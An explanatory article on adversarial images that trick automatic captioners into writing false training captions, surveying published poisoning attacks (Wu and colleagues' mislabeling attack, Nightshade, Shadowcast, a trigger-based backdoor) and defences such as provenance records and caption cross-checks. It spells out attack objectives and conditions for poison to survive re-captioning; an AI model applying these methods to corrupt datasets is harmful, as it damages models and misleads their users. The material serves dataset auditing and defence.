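# Adversarial images that make automatic captioners write false training text

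## How a picture can put false words into a training set

Image generators and vision-language models (models that take in a picture and produce words about it) learn from large collections of images paired with text. For years that text came from the web page where the image appeared. Now it is often written by a vision-language model, called a *captioner* when used this way. Replacing or supplementing the original text with the captioner's text is called *re-captioning*. This gives better descriptions, but an attacker who controls only an image can alter its pixels so that the captioner describes something else. The false description then enters the training set as ordinary machine-written text.

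*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who alters photographs of statues, changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so that a captioner describes cats instead. An image generator trained on these photographs and captions then draws a statue when a user asks for a cat. The researchers, at the University of Chicago, tested the attack on working models, and in one case a request for a cow produced sunflowers.

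The statue is the *visible concept*, which a person sees in the altered image, and the cat is the *written concept*, which the captioner writes instead. Wu and colleagues call these the reference concept and the target concept. The attack damages the written concept. The trained model no longer responds correctly to the word "cat", although the attacker never altered a picture of a cat, edited a caption or tampered with either model.

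### What the text in a training pair does

A *training pair* is an image and a text that is supposed to describe it, such as a photograph of a harbour and the caption "fishing boats at low tide". An image generator learns from millions of these pairs which visual features go with which words, so that it can later make a picture from words.

A model that learns to describe pictures uses the same pairs in reverse, with the picture as input and the caption as the answer. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the open model LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) turned about 595,000 image–caption pairs into one-turn exercises for the first stage of training. Each exercise consisted of the picture, a request to describe it briefly, and the caption as the correct answer. Nothing in the exercise tests whether the caption is true. If the caption described a cat where the picture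 showed a statue, training would treat a correct description of the statue as an error.

Captioners also make mistakes without being attacked. Those mistakes probably scatter over many subjects and in many directions, whereas an attacker's false captions all tie the same word to the same wrong picture. A large training set also gives less protection than one might expect. Wu and colleagues point out that even a very large set may hold so few pictures of any single concept that an attacker can outweigh them.

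### How a captioner gets from pixels to words

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides such a model into three parts. The first, the *vision encoder*, turns pixels into numbers. A common type cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, converts each square into a list of numbers, and then adjusts each list based on all the others. These lists are the image's *features*. The encoder is meant to produce similar features for images with similar content, so two photographs of cats in different rooms may have similar features even if they differ in nearly every pixel.

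Next comes a connecting layer, which converts the features into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, as Liu and colleagues built it, this layer is a single matrix multiplication. The language model comes last and writes the caption one word (strictly, one word or piece of a word) at a time. Vo gives the probability of a whole caption as a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

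Here t₁ to tₙ are the words, v stands for the features, and the vertical bar means "given". Every factor contains the features but not the pixels, so the language model can't check the features against the photograph. If the features of a statue photograph lie close to those of a cat photograph, "cat" becomes a likely word and "marble" an unlikely one. Each new word also depends on the words before it, so a caption that begins with a cat tends to continue about the cat, and the result is a fluent, consistent sentence about the wrong thing.

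So an attacker can leave the language model alone. The objective in Wu and colleagues' basic attack is to find a small change δ to the statue photograph x_r that brings its features as near as possible to those of a real cat photograph x_t:

minimise Dist(φ(x_r + δ), φ(x_t)), subject to |δ| < ε

where φ is the encoder, Dist measures how far apart two sets of features lie, and ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel value. No sentence appears in the objective.

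Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, had already steered captioners this way without knowing anything about the language model. They had much more success when they targeted the encoder's internal layers than when they targeted its final classification layer. That fits the account above, since the language model takes its input from an internal layer, not from the classification. In one example, the target sentence described a dog sitting beside a bottle. Attempts that missed the sentence still produced captions about a dog, which would often be enough for someone who wants to corrupt a training set.

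The same weakness is present in newer open models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the encoders of four of them and got one model to describe a military tank as an ambulance. The encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. Their results also show that reaching the encoder doesn't guarantee control over the words. With randomly matched pictures, the attacks produced the intended description for at most about 2% of images on Phi-3.5-Vision and about 47% on Granite-Vision. Making the description wrong in any way worked at least 93% of the time on every model. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a poisoner who wants "cat" to mean statue, because that requires the intended description.

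### The terms, with examples

An *adversarial image* is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it while a person sees little or no change. The statue photograph is an example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a related case in which a vision system mistook stop signs for speed limit signs.

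The *perturbation budget* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, the ε in the formula above. Wu and colleagues mostly use 16 out of 255, about 6% of the range, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Some papers write the budget as a fraction of one instead. The 0.05 in Zini and colleagues' experiments is roughly 13 out of 255.

*White-box* access means the attacker has the captioner's weights and can calculate how each pixel changes the features. Anyone who downloads LLaVA has this access to it. *Black-box* access means the attacker doesn't have the weights, as when someone sends pictures to Google's Vertex AI and reads the captions it returns.

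*Data poisoning* means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. *Dirty-label poison* pairs an image with text that is plainly false about what it visibly shows, such as an untouched photograph of a statue with the text "a cat". *Clean-label poison* pairs true text with misleading pixels, such as a photograph of a cat, with the text "a cat", whose pixels carry hidden features of a statue. Attackers who use clean-label poison may take care to make the text true. In *Shadowcast* (2024), a vision-language model first captioned each picture, and a language model then reworded the caption to emphasize the intended concept, so that a human reviewer would find that the text matched the picture.

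The statue picture with the cat caption has the effect of dirty-label poison, but here the dataset builder's own captioning tool wrote the false label.

The *CLIP score* measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and the score measures the similarity between the features they produce. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging captions without human-written ones to compare against, and dataset builders now widely use it as a filter. In Wu and colleagues' data, the captions of ordinary images averaged 0.31, and they report that trainers typically throw out pairs below 0.2. A cut-off from one paper may not fit the scale used in another. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) multiplies the similarity by 2.5, so a pair that scores 0.31 on the plain scale would score about 0.78 on that one.

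### From a wrong caption to poisoned data

Researchers have known since September 2017 that an altered picture can make a captioner write a chosen caption. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked DenseCap, a model that picks out regions of a picture and captions each one. They had full access to the model. In one test they aimed five chosen captions at each of 1,000 images and failed on only 17 of the 5,000 combinations. The standard was lenient, because only one of the model's five top captions had to resemble the chosen one. DenseCap still found the right regions throughout. For example, it correctly located some plates but labelled them all "a window on a building". The group also made several altered copies of a single photograph. The copies looked identical to one another, but each produced a different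 false caption.

Three months later Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, did the same to Show-and-Tell, which writes one caption for the whole image. They assigned target sentences at random and succeeded 95.8% of the time. A stop sign at the side of a road became a brown teddy bear on a bed. (Both groups claimed to be first. Aafaq and colleagues give the credit to Xu.)

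These percentages are weak evidence about today's captioners, which use different encoders and far larger language models. But today's captioners still have a language component that gets all its information about the picture from an encoder.

The 2017 papers treated the wrong caption itself as the failure. This is usually called *evasion*, where an altered input fools a finished model. The literature generally treats it separately from *poisoning*, which corrupts the data before a model has finished learning. Wu and colleagues combine the two. A captioner's output becomes another model's training text, so fooling the captioner is a way to poison the other model. This suits an attacker because the false caption arrives among millions of ordinary ones, and Wu and colleagues think it impractical to verify captions at that volume.

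### Two links, and the order of the questions

For the attack to work, the captioner has to write the false text, and the trained model has to learn from it. Wu and colleagues tested the two steps separately. In the white-box setting, their three captioners wrote the false text for 71% to 93% of the altered images, and the trained generators failed on a poisoned concept about nine times in ten.

In the experiment behind the second figure, every poisoned pair already carried a successful false caption, so the figure isn't the success rate of the whole attack. A real attacker wouldn't know which images had worked and would have to place more of them to make up for the failures. If one altered image in four produces the false caption, the attacker needs four times as many images to get the same number of false pairs.

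The attack fails if either link breaks. If the captioner isn't fooled, it writes "statue", and the image adds no false example of "cat". If it is fooled, the builder may still discard the pair for a low CLIP score, or the training set may hold so many true pictures of cats that the false ones make little difference. A defender needs to break only one link, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other. A captioner that resists most attacks could still let through enough false pairs to corrupt what a model learns about a rare concept.

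Someone who assembles a training set, or has to judge one, can take the questions in this order:

1. Where in the pipeline does a machine write or rewrite the text? If it does so nowhere, this particular attack has nothing to work on.
2. Which kinds of altered image keep their effect once a captioner has replaced the text that came with them?
3. How far can an attacker steer the captioner in use, with its weights and without them?
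4. How many false pairs would it take to change the trained model, for the concepts that matter in this set?
5. Which checks are worth their cost, on the images before captioning and on the pairs before training?

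## Finding where a machine writes the training text

Anyone who assembles or evaluates a dataset first has to find every place where a model generates text from images. For each group of images, it helps to establish where they came from, who could have altered them before they were captioned, which model generated the text, and whether anyone kept their original text.

### What the makers of image generators disclose

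Wu and colleagues reviewed the papers and official documentation of 13 image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022) to Nvidia's SANA (October 2024). They noted whether each one used internet images, whether a vision-language model captioned them, and whether that captioner's weights are public. They found no concrete information about training images or captions for three of the generators (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Nine of the other ten explicitly used images from the internet.

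Image generators began shifting to machine captions with DALL-E 3 in 2023. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's report on that model was the first to state that machine captions significantly improved an image generator. Eight of the ten documented generators in the survey, DALL-E 3 and all the later ones, use them. The other two are early versions of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI and Google captioned their images with in-house models. The makers of the other six used public captioners, to which an attacker has white-box access. Several generators may also share one public captioner, in which case the same altered image could damage all of them.

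The survey covers only what companies chose to disclose, and it stops in October 2024, so it omits two years of newer models. Someone judging a newer generator can look for the captioner's name in that model's documentation. If the maker doesn't name one, it seems safer to assume that a machine wrote the captions, since every maker in the survey that documented its data after DALL-E 3 had used machine-written captions.

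Even when a developer names the captioners it used, you may not be able to tell which one wrote a particular caption. For SANA, Nvidia had several captioners describe each image and then picked one caption at random, giving better odds to captions with higher CLIP scores.

### Text written from pixels and text written from other text

Vision-language models usually learn in two stages, first from a large set of image–caption pairs and then from *visual instruction data*, which consists of requests about pictures together with model answers. Machines write much of the text in both stages, but some of it doesn't depend on the pixels.

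LLaVA's instruction data includes about 23,000 detailed descriptions of photographs that GPT-4 wrote without seeing them. It worked from short captions that people had written and the coordinates of objects that people had marked. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ShareGPT4V*, criticize this method because GPT-4 had to guess details and got some of them wrong. But an attacker can't change such a description by changing the photograph's pixels.

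Chen and colleagues replaced those 23,000 descriptions with captions from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images as input. The new captions were more detailed and accurate, but they were also the first in that part of the data that an adversarial image could have corrupted. Anyone checking training text for this risk therefore has to find out both whether a machine wrote it and whether that machine received the image as input.

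### Tracing ShareGPT4V

ShareGPT4V is a good dataset to practise on because its makers, Chen and colleagues, documented it well. They first had GPT-4V describe about 100,000 images, the *seed set*. They then trained their own captioner, Share-Captioner, on those descriptions and had it describe 1.2 million images, which took about 44 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor. The table lists both parts alongside the older collections they compare them with.

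| Text | Images | Writer | Did the writer see the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 118,000 | People | Yes |
| LLaVA descriptions | 23,000 | GPT-4 | No |
| BLIP captions | 558,000 | BLIP, an earlier captioner | Yes |
| ShareGPT4V seed set | about 100,000 | GPT-4V | Yes |
| ShareGPT4V pretraining set | 1.2 million | Share-Captioner | Yes |

GPT-4V wrote only about 8% of the captions, although the dataset's name suggests that it wrote them all. Chen and colleagues disclose this, but a later project that copies the captions may keep the name and leave out the disclosure.

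About 70,000 of the seed images come from COCO and SAM, two fixed research collections. Another 31,000 or so, about 30% of the seed set, come from the web, mostly through the web datasets LAION, Conceptual Captions and SBU. The web share rises to about 45% in the larger set because Chen and colleagues included the 558,000 web images used to train LLaVA-1.5.

An attacker could alter the web images more easily than the COCO images. COCO dates from 2014, three years before the first attacks on captioners, so it is unlikely to contain an adversarial image unless someone has tampered with a copy. A web collection such as LAION-400M is essentially a list of web addresses with captions, and whoever controls an address when the dataset builder downloads from it decides which image arrives.

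*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports what that control would cost. The researchers selected suitable captions in LAION-400M whose images were hosted on domains that anyone could buy for a total of $1,000. They simulated the attack on their own copy of the data, so no one else's was affected. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, changed how the trained model classified a chosen image in 60% of cases.

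The simulated attacker couldn't edit captions, so the researchers chose captions that already suited the purpose and changed the pictures that went with them. A captioner would overwrite those captions, and this version of the attack would probably fail against a re-captioned set. But the same $1,000 would also have let the buyer serve adversarial images to the captioner. (The price is from 2023 and may have changed.)

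The original text is harder to trace. Each of the 558,000 web images has had at least three texts. The web page supplied the first, BLIP wrote another, and Share-Captioner later wrote the one in ShareGPT4V. An auditor could compare all three using the parent datasets, provided that each image still has an identifier linking it to them.

Some outside text also reached GPT-4V through its instructions. For about 1,000 pictures of landmarks and celebrities, Chen and colleagues used prompts with a slot for the name of the place or person. If one of those captions has the wrong name, the mistake may have come from the prompt rather than the image. An auditor with only the image and the caption couldn't tell which.

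### How a false seed caption could spread

Suppose an attacker gets an altered photograph of a statue into the seed set and GPT-4V describes it as a cat. The false pair can directly harm a model trained on it, although a single pair would do little damage. Chen and colleagues drew 23,000 of the roughly 100,000 seed captions for the last training stage of their own model, ShareGPT4V-7B, so any one seed pair had about a 23% chance of being used.

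The other route is through the second captioner, Share-Captioner. If enough false pairs teach it to call statues cats, it will also mislabel ordinary photographs of statues. For example, if one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million images showed a statue and Share-Captioner called 5% of those statues cats, it would create 60 new false pairs. These photographs are unaltered, so a search for altered pixels would miss them.

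Would the second captioner learn this? That depends on what its vision encoder makes of the altered photograph. If the alteration fools the second encoder as well, Share-Captioner receives cat-like features together with the word "cat", which agrees with every real cat it has seen, and it learns nothing false about statues. It learns the wrong lesson only if its encoder still registers a statue. Oddly, then, an alteration that fools every encoder should spread less by this route than one that fools only the first. (The universal one would still fool the second captioner directly, on any altered image that it had to describe.)

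Correct captions would also weaken the attack. If one in 1,000 images showed a statue, the seed set would hold about 100 correctly described statues, and the attacker would probably need dozens of false captions to offset them. Getting those would require fooling GPT-4V without access to its weights.

Neither paper tests any of this. Wu and colleagues followed false captions for one generation, from a captioner into an image generator. Chen and colleagues tested the quality of Share-Captioner's captions. Ten volunteers compared them with GPT-4V's on 100 images, preferring GPT-4V's 38.2% of the time and Share-Captioner's 35.3%, and rating the rest as comparable. These results make the spread plausible, because a captioner that matches its teacher this closely may also reproduce its teacher's mistakes, but they don't demonstrate it.

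The comparison wasn't designed to catch false captions and would probably have missed rare ones. If one caption in 1,000 were false, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Chen and colleagues also compared the parts of speech in the two sets of captions and found nearly identical proportions, with nouns at 27.3% and 27.4%. Replacing "cat" with "statue" wouldn't change those proportions, because both words are nouns.

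Chen and colleagues also trusted the captions enough to train more of the model on them. Earlier projects generally left the vision encoder unchanged during the first stage of training, which Chen and colleagues consider sensible when poor captions might damage it. With better captions, they also trained the later half of the encoder's layers, and the model's score on MME, a test of visual perception, rose from 1,515 to 1,567. Any false captions in the set would have been used to train those layers too.

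Second-generation captioners also change which model an attacker has to fool. Chen and colleagues planned to release Share-Captioner publicly, which would give attackers full access to its weights. When someone labels a new dataset with it, the descriptions are in the style of GPT-4V, but the attacker only has to fool Share-Captioner.

### Why the false caption looks like ordinary data

Automatic captioning gives false text a respectable origin. For example, a photographer's page might pair an altered picture with the honest text "marble statue in a garden". The dataset builder downloads the picture, and the captioner writes a sentence about a cat. The attacker has written nothing false, so a search for suspicious uploads or repeated phrases finds nothing. The caption is also fluent and of normal length. In Wu and colleagues' tests, captions for altered images averaged about 120 characters,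 much like those for ordinary ones. The dataset's documentation correctly credits the caption to a well-known model.

Then the builder throws away "marble statue in a garden", the only text that contradicts the caption. The next project copies the picture and the caption about the cat, perhaps without noting which captioner wrote it.

If a person had typed a false caption by hand, an investigator could go back to the page and see who typed it. When a captioner writes the false caption, the investigator can trace it only to the builder's own software, and the natural explanation is that the software made a mistake, since captioners do make them. One false caption isn't enough to tell an attack from an error, but a group of them might be, for example if forty pictures of statues from the same few websites were all captioned as cats. Investigators can see that pattern only if they can sort the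 images by source.

Re-captioning can also remove a false caption. If the next builder uses a captioner that the alteration doesn't fool, the new caption will correctly include "statue" again. But the altered picture stays in the collection, and a later captioner can misread a picture that an earlier one described correctly. A clean audit of BLIP's captions for those 558,000 web images would therefore reveal little about Share-Captioner's captions.

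### Records that preserve the evidence

An investigator can undo much of this laundering if the builder keeps a few things for each pair:

- the web address, the download date and a *hash* of the image file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does)
- the original text, or a note that there was none
- the captioner's exact version, the prompt and the settings
- the image as the captioner read it, after any resizing or compression
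- every candidate caption, if several captioners competed
- the parent dataset and the image's identifier in it, if the builder copied the pair

The hash shows whether an address now delivers a different picture from the one somebody recorded earlier, so it would reveal a swap made by someone who had bought the domain. It can't detect alterations made before the first person downloaded the picture.

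An investigator who knows the captioner's exact version can also test whether the captioner itself was poisoned. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on corrupting image generators, describes poisoning the captioner as an indirect attack. A poisoned captioner and an adversarial image may leave the same false caption in the finished dataset. To tell them apart, the investigator can run a trusted copy of the same captioner on the stored image, several times if its output varies. If the trusted copy also writes the false caption, "cat", the image is probably at fault. If it keeps writing the correct one, "statue", the builder's captioner is suspect.

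The original text and the hashes take up too little storage to justify not keeping them. For 1.2 million images, 32-byte hashes take up about 38 megabytes, and 100 characters of original text per image take up about 120 megabytes. The images need far more space, but a builder who can't keep them all could keep those from sources that outsiders can change.

### Mixing original and machine captions

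Some builders use both web captions and machine captions. Chen and colleagues mention projects that filter and blend the two, and one, VeCLIP, that has a language model merge them. Using both may offer some protection, depending on who controls the web caption, because it may contradict a false machine caption.

Suppose the training set contains N altered statue pictures, the captioner calls a share m of them cats, and training uses the machine caption a share p of the time and the original text otherwise. If the original texts truthfully mention statues, the expected number of false pairs in one pass through the data is

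N × m × p

If the original texts also say "cat", it is

N × (m × p + 1 − p)

With 100 pictures and a mislabel rate of 70%, machine captions alone give 70 false pairs. An even mixture of machine captions and original texts reduces that to 35 if the original texts are true, and the other 65 pairs correctly label the picture "statue". If the original texts are false, the mixture raises the number to 85, because the captioner would have corrected 30 of them and mixing restores half of those.

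Someone who runs a website can write any text beside a picture. Even a buyer of expired domains, who can't edit the captions in a published list, can choose addresses whose captions already contain "cat", much as in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Mixing therefore helps mainly against people who control the picture but not the words, such as an artist whose work appears on someone else's page.

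Against this threat, the original caption is probably more useful as a check on the machine caption than as training text. The builder can train on the machine caption and set the pair aside for inspection when the original names a different subject. Many web captions are too poor for this check because they are only a file name or a label like "photo 3". But the comparison takes little work once the builder has both captions.

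### Who might alter the images

A shoe company could alter photographs of its own shoes so that captioners describe a competitor's. An image generator trained on these images and captions would tend to draw the company's shoes when a user asked for the competitor's. A political group could try something similar with a rival party's symbols. Wu and colleagues report no case of either, and such an attacker would also need the captioner to write the intended description, not just a wrong one.

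Others want to damage AI models in general. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a project that began in January 2026, whose members ask website owners to feed poisoned data to AI companies' web crawlers. Their stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an unnamed insider says they work for major US AI companies. The project shows that some people will openly organize to put bad data where crawlers collect it, and adversarial images would suit their purpose. However, the poisoned data is faulty computer code, so the project is not evidence of attacks on captioners.

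Artists have a narrower aim, which is to deter people from training on their work without permission. Wu and colleagues share this aim. Three of them also developed Glaze, which alters artwork to hinder image generators from copying an artist's style, and Nightshade, which poisons generators that train on the altered pictures. Wu and colleagues think attacks on captioners could strengthen the deterrent. An artist has an easier task than the shoe company, because almost any wrong caption makes a scraped picture less useful and lowers the quality of the dataset. The attack doesn't have to turn one particular word into another.

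A builder can address this motive by leaving out the work of artists who object, though this wouldn't work on a saboteur. The builder loses some useful pictures, but the artists no longer have a reason to alter them.

Wu and colleagues announced a tool for visual artists called Hemlock, based on their attack. The Glaze project's page *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* offers Glaze, its web version WebGlaze and Nightshade, but neither that page nor the project's list of publications and press coverage mentions Hemlock. The researchers may have given it to some artists privately or changed its name. They have already published the code for their three white-box attacks, so a technically skilled person doesn't have to wait for Hemlock. A finished tool would mainly add users who would never run research code, and they would produce many more altered pictures from many unrelated sources.

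## Working out which altered images survive re-captioning

Some altered images do no harm once a captioner has rewritten their captions. The outcome depends on whether the captioner and the trained model each misread the image. The trained model misreads an image if the features it computes for that image resemble those of something else.

If someone alters a photograph of a statue so that at least one model might mistake the statue for a cat, there are four possible outcomes.

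| Captioner's reading | Trained model's reading | Caption | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue | Statue | "statue" | Statues go with "statue" (true) |
| Cat | Statue | "cat" | Statues go with "cat" (false) |
| Statue | Cat | "statue" | Cats go with "statue" (false) |
| Cat | Cat | "cat" | Cats go with "cat" (roughly true) |

The pair teaches something false only when the two models disagree about the picture. If both take the statue for a cat, their errors largely cancel out. (If one takes it for a cat and the other for a dog, they don't.)

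The damaged word also differs. A false "cat" caption damages the word "cat", but if an image generator learns to connect cats with "statue", it will draw a cat when a user asks for a statue. Anyone who finds altered statue pictures in a training set should therefore test the trained model on both words.

### When neither model misreads the picture

In this case, the captioner writes "statue", the model trained on that caption also detects a statue, and the pair is as good as any other. Many altered images probably fall into this group because their makers designed them for a different model. Wu and colleagues' basic attack produced the intended description less than 1% of the time on captioners it wasn't designed for.

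Wu and colleagues conclude that re-captioning also defeats ordinary dirty-label poison, in which someone falsifies the text by hand, because the captioner overwrites the false text. It should also defeat ImgTrojan, an attack that *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes, in which the attacker replaces the caption of a harmless picture with a malicious prompt. This works only if the builder discards the old text and doesn't show it to the captioner.

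### When only the captioner misreads it

Wu and colleagues' attack works only if the alteration doesn't also fool the image generator. They didn't set out to test this, but one of their comparisons bears on it. They trained some generators on altered pictures with the captioner's false text, and others on unaltered pictures with equally false text added by hand. If the alteration had also fooled the generators, the altered pictures should have done much less damage than the unaltered ones, but they did about as much or more. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on the attacked concepts 95% of the time with altered pictures and 85% with unaltered ones, and two larger generators showed almost no difference.

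The altered pairs also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a higher training loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit a pair. If the generator had processed an altered picture as a cat, the loss with the caption "cat" should have been lower than for an ordinary statue.

### When only the trained model misreads it

An attacker can also target the trained model instead of the captioner. The caption is then true, and re-captioning doesn't remove the poison.

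*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used altered images against image generators. To corrupt the word "dog", it altered photographs of dogs so that a generator's features for them resembled those of cats. Wu and colleagues later used an objective of the same form against captioners, but they measured distance in the features of a captioner's encoder, whereas *Nightshade* used the generator's own feature extractor.

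A generator trained on enough of these pictures, with text that correctly mentions dogs, draws cats when a user asks for a dog.

To test re-captioning as a defence, Shan and colleagues discarded all the text in the poisoned training set, had BLIP write new captions, and trained on the re-captioned images. BLIP often still named the poisoned concept or something related to it, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. They think this is because a generator's feature extractor learns to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture, whereas captioners mostly rely on encoders trained to match pictures with text, which depends more on the general content. An alteration can therefore change the generator's features a great deal while barely changing the captioner's.

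Shan and colleagues also tested a filter that scores how well each text fits its picture. They set it so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs, and it caught 47% of the Nightshade pairs. It should have caught only about 10% if the alterations had no effect on the filter's encoder. The alterations apparently affected the encoder's output for many of these pictures, but usually not enough to change what a captioner wrote.

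Shan and colleagues suggest that re-captioning could work with a more robust captioner that extracts the correct text from poisoned pictures. That seems doubtful, because the attack needs an altered photograph of a dog to be captioned "dog", which is the correct text. A better captioner would produce that caption more often and so make the poison more reliable.

It is less clear how well this attack transfers between generators. Wu and colleagues write that clean-label poison made for one model probably has little effect on others. But Shan and colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with Wu's, had already measured success rates of 72% to 90% when the attacker prepared the images on one generator and a different one trained on them. These measurements are stronger evidence than the remark, at least for the four older generators tested.

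Dataset builders who collect art from the web are probably more likely to encounter Nightshade than the attack on captioners. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release.

### The same idea against vision-language models

*Shadowcast* poisons the training data of models that describe pictures. In one test, the attacker altered photographs of Joe Biden so that their features resembled those of photographs of Donald Trump, and paired them with text about Biden. The model learned to connect Trump's features with Biden's name, and then identified ordinary photographs of Trump as Biden.

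The experiments trained LLaVA-1.5 on a set that included 3,500 clean, detailed descriptions. About 50 poisoned pairs, or 1.4% of that number, made the model misname Trump in more than 95% of new photographs of him. The same number of pairs made it mistake a "check engine" light for a "low fuel" light more than 80% of the time. The attack also worked on matters of opinion, for example making the model describe junk food as healthy. Scores on two general tests of visual question answering hardly changed, so a builder who checked only those would have missed the damage.

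These results don't show what re-captioning would do, because in the main experiments the captioner that drafted the attacker's text worked from the *unaltered* photographs. A captioner given the altered ones might have written something else.

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who could change the pictures in two research datasets but not the existing captions and answers. In this *backdoor* attack, the trained model behaves normally until a picture contains a hidden pattern, the *trigger*. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger made four vision-language models describe people as dogs 84% to 88% of the time in captioning tests.

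That would be strong evidence that an attacker can corrupt such a model through pictures alone, but the result may not be robust. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran the same attack while testing a defence and recorded a success measure of only 4.4% before any filtering. Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the figures from Guo and colleagues are better treated as a claim that needs replication.

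### When both models misread it

Suppose the captioner and the trained model use the same vision encoder, and the encoder is *frozen*, meaning training doesn't change its weights. This is common in the training stage called *visual instruction tuning*. In both models, the encoder then gives the altered image of the statue nearly the same features as an image of a cat.

Call the shared encoder φ, the altered statue x′ and the cat photograph that the attacker imitated x_t. The captioner writes a caption c about a cat. The trained model has adjustable weights θ, and for this pair it learns by reducing the loss

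L(θ) = −log p(c | φ(x′); θ)

The pixels enter this expression only through φ. The attack succeeds on the captioner by making φ(x′) close to φ(x_t), so

L(θ) ≈ −log p(c | φ(x_t); θ)

which is the loss for the real cat photograph with the same caption. If small changes in the features cause only small changes in the update to θ, the two pairs push the weights in almost the same direction. The attacker has in effect added another cat picture to the set, which is why an alteration that fooled Share-Captioner as well as GPT-4V would teach it almost nothing false about statues.

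The caption suits the cat photograph too. Wu and colleagues used CLIP scores to measure how well the false captions fitted the imitated pictures. The false captions scored 90% to 97% as high as the captions that the same captioners wrote for those pictures.

This argument rests on reasoning, and no published test of it has turned up, but some of its premises have support. Zini and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare a picture on an open model and use it against any system with the same encoder, which is why both models would misread it. *Shadowcast* supports the claim that training follows the features and not the visible picture. Its model trained on pictures that a person would recognize as Biden, captioned with Biden's name, and learned something false about Trump.

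By this argument, re-captioning could stop Shadowcast from working. If the builder's captioner used the encoder that the attacker targeted, it would tend to describe the altered photographs of Biden as showing Trump, and the text would match the image features again. A captioner with a different encoder would probably describe Biden correctly and preserve the poison, unless it wrote only "a man in a dark suit" and left out the name that the attack depends on.

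The weakest step is the approximation, because the attacker matches the features imperfectly and some trace of the statue may remain. One such pair would hardly matter, but if the same trace appeared in hundreds of pairs, the model might learn to connect it with "cat". A captioner can also write "cat" when the match is fairly loose, because the attacker only has to make that word likely. Measuring how much false training this leaves would take an experiment.

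### What changes if the encoder is trained too

Some builders also train part of the encoder, as ShareGPT4V does. At first this makes no difference, because the trained model starts with the captioner's encoder and so encodes the altered image as a cat. The caption matches, so the loss is low and the pair causes only a small update.

But the rest of the training data also changes the encoder, and the attacker tuned the alteration to the original weights. After enough updates, the encoder might detect the statue again. Because the caption would still be "cat", a pair that began as nearly harmless would become dirty-label poison partway through training. Repeated training on altered statues captioned "cat" might instead teach the encoder to associate the alteration itself with cats. The model would then stay vulnerable to altered pictures but continue to recognize ordinary statues.

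Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much training changes the encoder and how early in training the altered pictures appear. If the builder trains only the later layers, the earlier layers still process the alteration as before, which may slow the drift. Nobody seems to have measured any of this.

### Giving both models the same copy of the picture

A shared encoder protects the trained model only if both models receive the same pixels. Suppose a builder captions image files and then compresses them for training. The captioner may label an altered image of a statue "cat", but compression may remove enough of the alteration that the trained model encodes it as a statue, so the caption no longer matches. Without compression, both models would have encoded the image as a cat, and the pair would have been nearly harmless.

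One defence that Wu and colleagues tested cleans a copy of each picture, captions the copy, and then trains on the original. This makes sense for an image generator that isn't fooled by the alteration, but it could harm a vision-language model that shares the captioner's frozen encoder. The captioner would correctly write "statue" from the cleaned copy, and the trained model would then connect that word with the cat-like features of the original, which is clean-label poisoning. Anyone who cleans pictures before captioning them for instruction data should therefore use the cleaned versions for training too, or at least test the effect of training on the originals.

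### Why image generators are the natural target

An image generator usually processes its training pictures with a different kind of extractor from the captioner's. In a *latent diffusion* model, the most common type when Shan and colleagues wrote, an autoencoder compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers from which it can rebuild the picture. If the picture is a statue with slightly altered pixels, the autoencoder has to rebuild a statue, so the compressed version must still represent one. The captioner may have labeled the same picture a cat, in which case the generator trains on a statue with a false caption.

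The attacker also doesn't need to know which generator will use the data. Nightshade has to shift the features of the trained model, whereas the attack on captioners puts the falsehood in the text, so any generator that registers the visible statue will learn to pair it with the false caption. The same altered pictures worked on all three generator designs that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned. If a generator learned from the captioner's own features, the two would no longer be separate, and the shared-encoder argument would apply to that generator too.

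In visual instruction tuning, the threat depends on which image encoders the captioner and the trained model use. It should be greatest when the attacker has the captioner's weights and the trained model uses a different encoder. Because the basic attack rarely works on other captioners, almost every image that fooled the captioner would then become a false training pair.

Attackers who don't know the captioner face a trade-off. They can prepare a picture against many public encoders at once, which makes it more likely to fool an unfamiliar captioner but also more likely to fool the trained model. If a picture fools the captioner with probability a and the trained model's encoder with probability b, and the two events are independent, the share of pictures that become false pairs is

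a × (1 − b)

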